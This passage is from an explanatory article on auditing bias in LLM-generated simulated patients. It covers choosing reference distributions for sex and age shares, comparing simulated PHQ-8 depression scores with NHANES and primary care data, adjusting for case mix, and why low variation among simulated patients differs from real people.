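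Docking and colleagues raised this objection themselves and found some support for it. They read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases, in which it used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to choose patients but cited no figures.

The objection can't explain errors where neither sex is typical. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases of 15 cardiovascular conditions. GPT-4 made 90% of its heart failure patients male, although about half of real ones are. It also made 88% of its patients with high blood pressure male, although women are a narrow majority of real ones and men about 49%.

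GPT-4o did better, but averaging over conditions could exaggerate the improvement because its errors went in both directions. It overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by 19 points on average, and women in the other four, by 17. The average excess of men is about 9 points if opposite errors cancel, but the average error is about 18 points if direction is ignored.

Zack and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference, while asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease. The first result doesn't settle whether the model was generating typical patients, because a model could use the real proportions and still generate a patient from the most common group when asked for a single case. Asking for 100 patients drawn at random from everyone with the disease would be a better test.

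The reference also has to describe the right patients. Krieger and colleagues took some of their real proportions from national health data and others from records of hospital stays. People in hospital with high blood pressure may differ in age and sex from everyone who has it. The prompts asked for a patient "presenting with" a condition, which could mean someone at a family doctor's office, so neither source is an exact match. This mismatch could explain an error of 5 points but is unlikely to explain one of 39.

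### Should patients resemble the general population?

Choosing a reference distribution is harder when the prompt names no disease. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) compares 250 United Kingdom patients played by GPT-3.5, and another 250 played by a small version of GPT-4, with the 2021 census of England and Wales.

The census describes everybody, including people who rarely see a doctor. Patients in a maternity clinic, a children's ward and a heart clinic should all differ from the general population, and probably from one another. A model that matched the census perfectly could therefore produce a poor mix of simulated patients for any of these settings.

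Some of the results are failures under any reference a medical school is likely to choose. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56, while 29% of the population is under 25 and 18% is 65 or older. No general medical practice has patients only between those ages. The small GPT-4 model made 92.8% of its patients male and used only nine combinations of first and last names for all 250. Whether GPT-3.5's 64.7% male share is a failure depends on the reference, because it is far from the census figure of 49% but close to the 61% that Krieger and colleagues report for real heart attack patients.

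The ethnicity result shows why an auditor should check the totals. Software estimated ethnicity from the patients' names and put 74.4% of GPT-3.5's patients in the White British group, exactly the census share. But the published counts for all ethnic groups add up to only about 231 of the 250 patients, and White British patients make up 80% of those 231. Names are also weak evidence of ethnicity, because the software would probably count a Black patient called John Smith as White British.

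For a course in general practice, the age, sex and ethnicity of general practice patients would be a better reference than the census. For a course meant to prepare students for rare patients as well as common ones, the school might choose more even proportions.

### Depression scores from four models

An April 2026 audit of simulated depression scores examines its references much more thoroughly. It used the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of eight symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 24. The usual threshold for moderate depression is 10.

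The audit described 120 demographic groups to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. The groups were every combination of five racial categories, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each model answered 30 times for each group under each of two framings, one written like a clinician's notes and the other like a self-description. This gave 28,800 sets of answers.

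The human reference was NHANES, a US government health survey that gives the same questions to a representative sample of adults. The simulated mean was 6.99 and the survey mean was 2.98, an excess of 4.01 points. The excess was between 2.75 and 5.48 points in every group that could be compared with the survey. Of the simulated patients, 18.2% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of adults.

A reader checking the cases one at a time would probably have missed this. Under a standard diagnostic rule, a person with a high total should also have marked low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients who scored 10 or more did.

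The objection about typical patients makes this result worse, because a model that always described the typical adult would have produced an average score that was too low, and the simulated patients' average was too high. The most common score among US adults is 0 and the median is 2, while the simulated patients' most common score was 8 and their median was 7.

### Making the two sides comparable

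The audit simulated groups of equal size, but real groups differ in size. Half of the simulated people were transgender, and they had much higher scores.

| Simulated group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Cisgender men | 6.57 |
| Cisgender women | 7.41 |
| Transgender men | 9.93 |
| Transgender women | 10.14 |

Averaging all four groups gives 8.51, which would raise the excess over the survey from 4.01 to 5.53 points. Most of that 1.52-point increase would come from the artificial mix of simulated patients, since transgender people are a small minority of the adults surveyed. The audit therefore compared the survey with only the 14,400 answers for cisgender people (those whose gender matches their sex at birth).

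The audit had no reference for the other half because NHANES doesn't record gender identity. Another federal survey covered both depression and gender identity in 2022, but no released file contains both sets of answers. Samples from clinics and advocacy groups exist, but the audit did not use them because they attract people in distress. Because of this failure of overlap, the audit can show that the models give transgender people higher scores, but not whether the difference is the right size.

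Even when the comparison is restricted to cisgender people, the rest of the mix is unrealistic, since each income level still makes up a third of the simulated patients. The audit's figures imply the following means.

| Income | Survey | Simulated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |
| Equal thirds | 3.20 | 6.99 | 3.79 |

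Standardizing the survey so that each income group counts for a third, as in the simulation, lowers the excess from 4.01 to 3.79. Weighting the simulated scores by the population's real income distribution instead would probably lower it more, because the excess is largest among low-income people, who are likely less than a third of adults.

The low-income reference was itself a poor match for the prompts. It covered people with incomes below 1.3 times the poverty line, but the prompts described someone who earned less than $35,000 and was on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Some people qualify for Medicaid because of a disability, so people on Medicaid are less healthy than others with similar incomes.

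| Reference for the low-income group | People in the survey | Mean | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $35,000 | 14,352 | 4.02 | 5.71 |
| Below 1.3 times the poverty line | 10,663 | 4.25 | 5.48 |
| Below 1.3 times the poverty line, on Medicaid | 2,545 | 5.45 | 4.28 |
| Income below $35,000, on Medicaid | 2,736 | 5.52 | 4.21 |

The audit kept 5.48 as its main figure so that all its references would depend on demographics alone. The last row is a better choice because the prompt specified Medicaid before the model answered, so adjusting for it can't hide anything the model did. With this reference for low-income people, the excess for equal thirds falls again, from 3.79 to 3.37.

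Differences in case mix also weaken one of the audit's conclusions about race. In the survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults. Among simulated groups matched on gender, income and relationship status, the Black groups scored 0.13 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.01. The audit concluded that the real disparity had disappeared, but the survey gap isn't adjusted for income. Low-income adults score 2.02 points higher than high-income adults. If the share of people with low instead of high incomes were 15 percentage points larger among Black adults, income alone would produce a gap of 0.15 × 2.02 = 0.30 points. A model that was exactly right within each income level would then show almost no racial gap in the matched comparison. The auditor needs to adjust the survey gap for income before comparing the two.

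The survey's date also affects the size of the excess. The audit's main reference pools surveys from 2005 to 2018. Using the 2021–2023 survey instead shrank the excess in every group but didn't eliminate it in any. The newer survey is closer in time to the models but smaller, and its largest standard error is 0.22 points, compared with 0.08 for the pooled surveys. Both errors are small compared with the excess.

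Some of the remaining difference may come from how the questions are asked. An interviewer asks the NHANES questions, while the models fill in a form, and people may admit to less in an interview than on a form. The audit can't separate this effect from an error by the models.

### Which patients the average should match

The prompts fit more than one reference distribution. They called for answers based on statistical likelihood in the US population, but they also described the person as a "standardized patient" and named a set of screening questionnaires. People who fill in such questionnaires at a clinic tend to be less healthy than adults in general, so the audit compared its simulated mean of 6.99 with several published averages.

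| Real people | Mean | Simulated mean minus real mean |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 2.98 | +4.01 |
| Primary care patients without severe depression, anxiety or physical symptoms | 3.60 | +3.39 |
| All primary care patients (reconstructed) | 4.58 to 5.64 | +1.35 to +2.41 |
| Veterans in primary care, about half with HIV | 5.64 | +1.35 |
| Members of a US internet panel | 6.38 | +0.61 |
| Patients starting antidepressants | 11.95 | −4.96 |

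The last three averages come from the PHQ-9, which adds a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. The audit subtracted the estimated score for that question. For patients starting antidepressants, this lowered the mean from 12.2 to 11.95.

The choice of reference moves the result by almost 9 points and reverses its sign. Changing the prompt from a self-description to a clinician's notes moved the simulated mean by only 0.32.

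The row for US adults shows that the models could not supply a representative sample of the population. This comparison also fits the explicit instruction in the prompt. The row for all primary care patients is the relevant one for a developer who wants to simulate people filling in forms in a doctor's waiting room.

The patients starting antidepressants are a poor reference for either purpose, because their study admitted only people who scored at least 7 and the prompts didn't mention treatment. These patients would be the right reference for an audit whose prompts did mention it. The row with a mean of 3.60 has the opposite problem, because it excludes people with high scores. The internet panel comes closest to the simulated mean, but its members chose to join, and such panels tend to report more depression than the public. A similar mean also doesn't imply a similar distribution. In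 the panel, 26.4% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 18.2% of the simulated patients on the PHQ-8.

### How far to trust the reconstructed figure

No published source gives an average for all primary care patients, so the audit reconstructed one from a 2008 study by Löwe and colleagues. The study's 2,091 patients fall into three groups:

- 1,759 had no severe symptoms of depression, anxiety or physical illness, and averaged 3.6.
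- 138 had severe depression and averaged 18.5.
- 194 had severe anxiety or physical symptoms but scored below 15 for depression. The study doesn't report their average.

If a is the missing average, the overall average is

(1,759 × 3.6 + 138 × 18.5 + 194a) / 2,091 = 4.25 + 0.093a.

The audit calculated its lower figure as if the third group averaged 3.6, like the healthiest patients, and its upper figure as if the group averaged 15. The lower assumption is cautious, because people with severe anxiety are usually more depressed than people without it. The upper one is slightly too high. Scores are whole numbers, so nobody in this group can have scored more than 14. Using 14 lowers the overall average from 5.64 to 5.55.

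The audit uses this range to divide the excess of 4.01 points. Moving from US adults to primary care patients without severe symptoms accounts for 3.60 − 2.98 = 0.62 points. Including patients with severe symptoms accounts for another 0.98 to 2.04 points, with a midpoint of about 1.5. This leaves 1.35 to 2.41 points unexplained.

The missing average is a minor weakness, since even an impossible value of 0 would raise the unexplained part only to 2.74. The other inputs matter more. They describe one sample from almost two decades ago, and the audit copied them from a table in a paywalled journal. Few readers can check that table, and nobody can recompute the inputs from the original data because the patients' individual answers aren't public. The range covers only uncertainty about the third group, not sampling error. The clinic patients also almost certainly had a different mix of incomes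 from the simulated ones.

The reconstruction shows that the patients' setting could account for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the crude excess, but it doesn't justify treating the remaining 1.35 to 2.41 points as the models' error. To measure that error, an auditor would need scores from a current group of clinic patients, along with their incomes and insurance.

Adding the adjustments together would also be a mistake. People on Medicaid score higher partly because they are less healthy, which also makes them more likely to be in a doctor's waiting room. Subtracting the full effect of Medicaid and the full effect of attending a clinic would count some of the same illness twice.

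### Why the design can test means but not variance

All 30 of the audit's answers for a group came from the same short description, such as a single Black woman with a low income. Thousands of real people fit that description, and some are severely depressed, but most are not.

A model that gives the group's mean score every time has the right mean but no variation. This is reasonable if the request was for the best estimate for one person, but wrong if each answer should represent a different person.

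The variance of scores in a population has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means.

The audit can estimate each group's mean score, and therefore the variance between groups. Repeated answers to one description don't necessarily estimate the variance within a group. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.65 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.11 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3.94 among US adults, but the use of single descriptions could be partly responsible for the smaller spread. Gemini and GLM-4.7 varied about as much as real people. This doesn't prove they were accurate, because exaggerated differences between groups also add variance. The gap between low- and high-income groups was 4.75 points in the models' answers, compared with 2.02 among real people.

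The same ambiguity affects the audit's finding about stability. Two answers to the same prompt fell into different severity bands 35% of the time with clinicians' notes and 32% with self-descriptions. This much disagreement is alarming if the answers are repeated assessments of one patient, but not obviously excessive if each answer represents a new person. Two randomly chosen US adults fall into different bands about 38% of the time, since 77% score from 0 to 4, 15% from 5 to 9, and the rest higher.

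To test variance, an auditor should ask for many distinct individuals or supply many different descriptions. *The Average Patient* (2026), a November study of 17 models, supplies different descriptions and also measures variation differently. It notes that an earlier version of the depression audit reported compressed variance, a result that was later withdrawn.

Its main method is to compare simulated patients only with real people who have the same total score. Suppose one person scores 3 on the first three questions of the PHQ-9 and 0 on the rest, and another scores 3 on the last three and 0 on the rest. Both total 9, but the differences between their answers add up to 18 points. Two simulated patients who score 1 on all nine questions also total 9, and their answers are identical.

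The total is part of the model's output, so matching on it removes any error in the average score. That would be over-adjustment in an audit of severity, but it helps test whether equally ill simulated patients differ from one another as much as real ones do. For PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, two real people with the same total differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two simulated patients did. At least 99% of the simulated patients had all the first eight symptoms. On this questionnaire and a similar one for anxiety, only 47% to 62% of matched real people had every symptom counted.

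Most of these real people came from general surveys, so *The Average Patient* repeated the comparison with 2,359 older adults entering a depression trial in rural China. These patients differed from one another 3.2 to 8.2 times as much as the simulated patients did, so using real patients as the reference doesn't remove the gap.

To test whether anyone imitating a patient would tick every symptom, the study used data from students whom researchers had asked to fake the after-effects of an injury. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. No model playing an injured student exceeded 0.37. The human ratio is imprecise because only 39 students were faking and 69 were injured, but its 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.03 is well above the models' figures.

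More varied descriptions only partly reduce the similarity among simulated patients. When the models answered the PHQ-9 once for each of 400 counseling clients described in detail, between 43% and 68% of their sets of answers were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% among real people with the same total scores. The short descriptions in the depression audit therefore can't be the only cause of the similarity.
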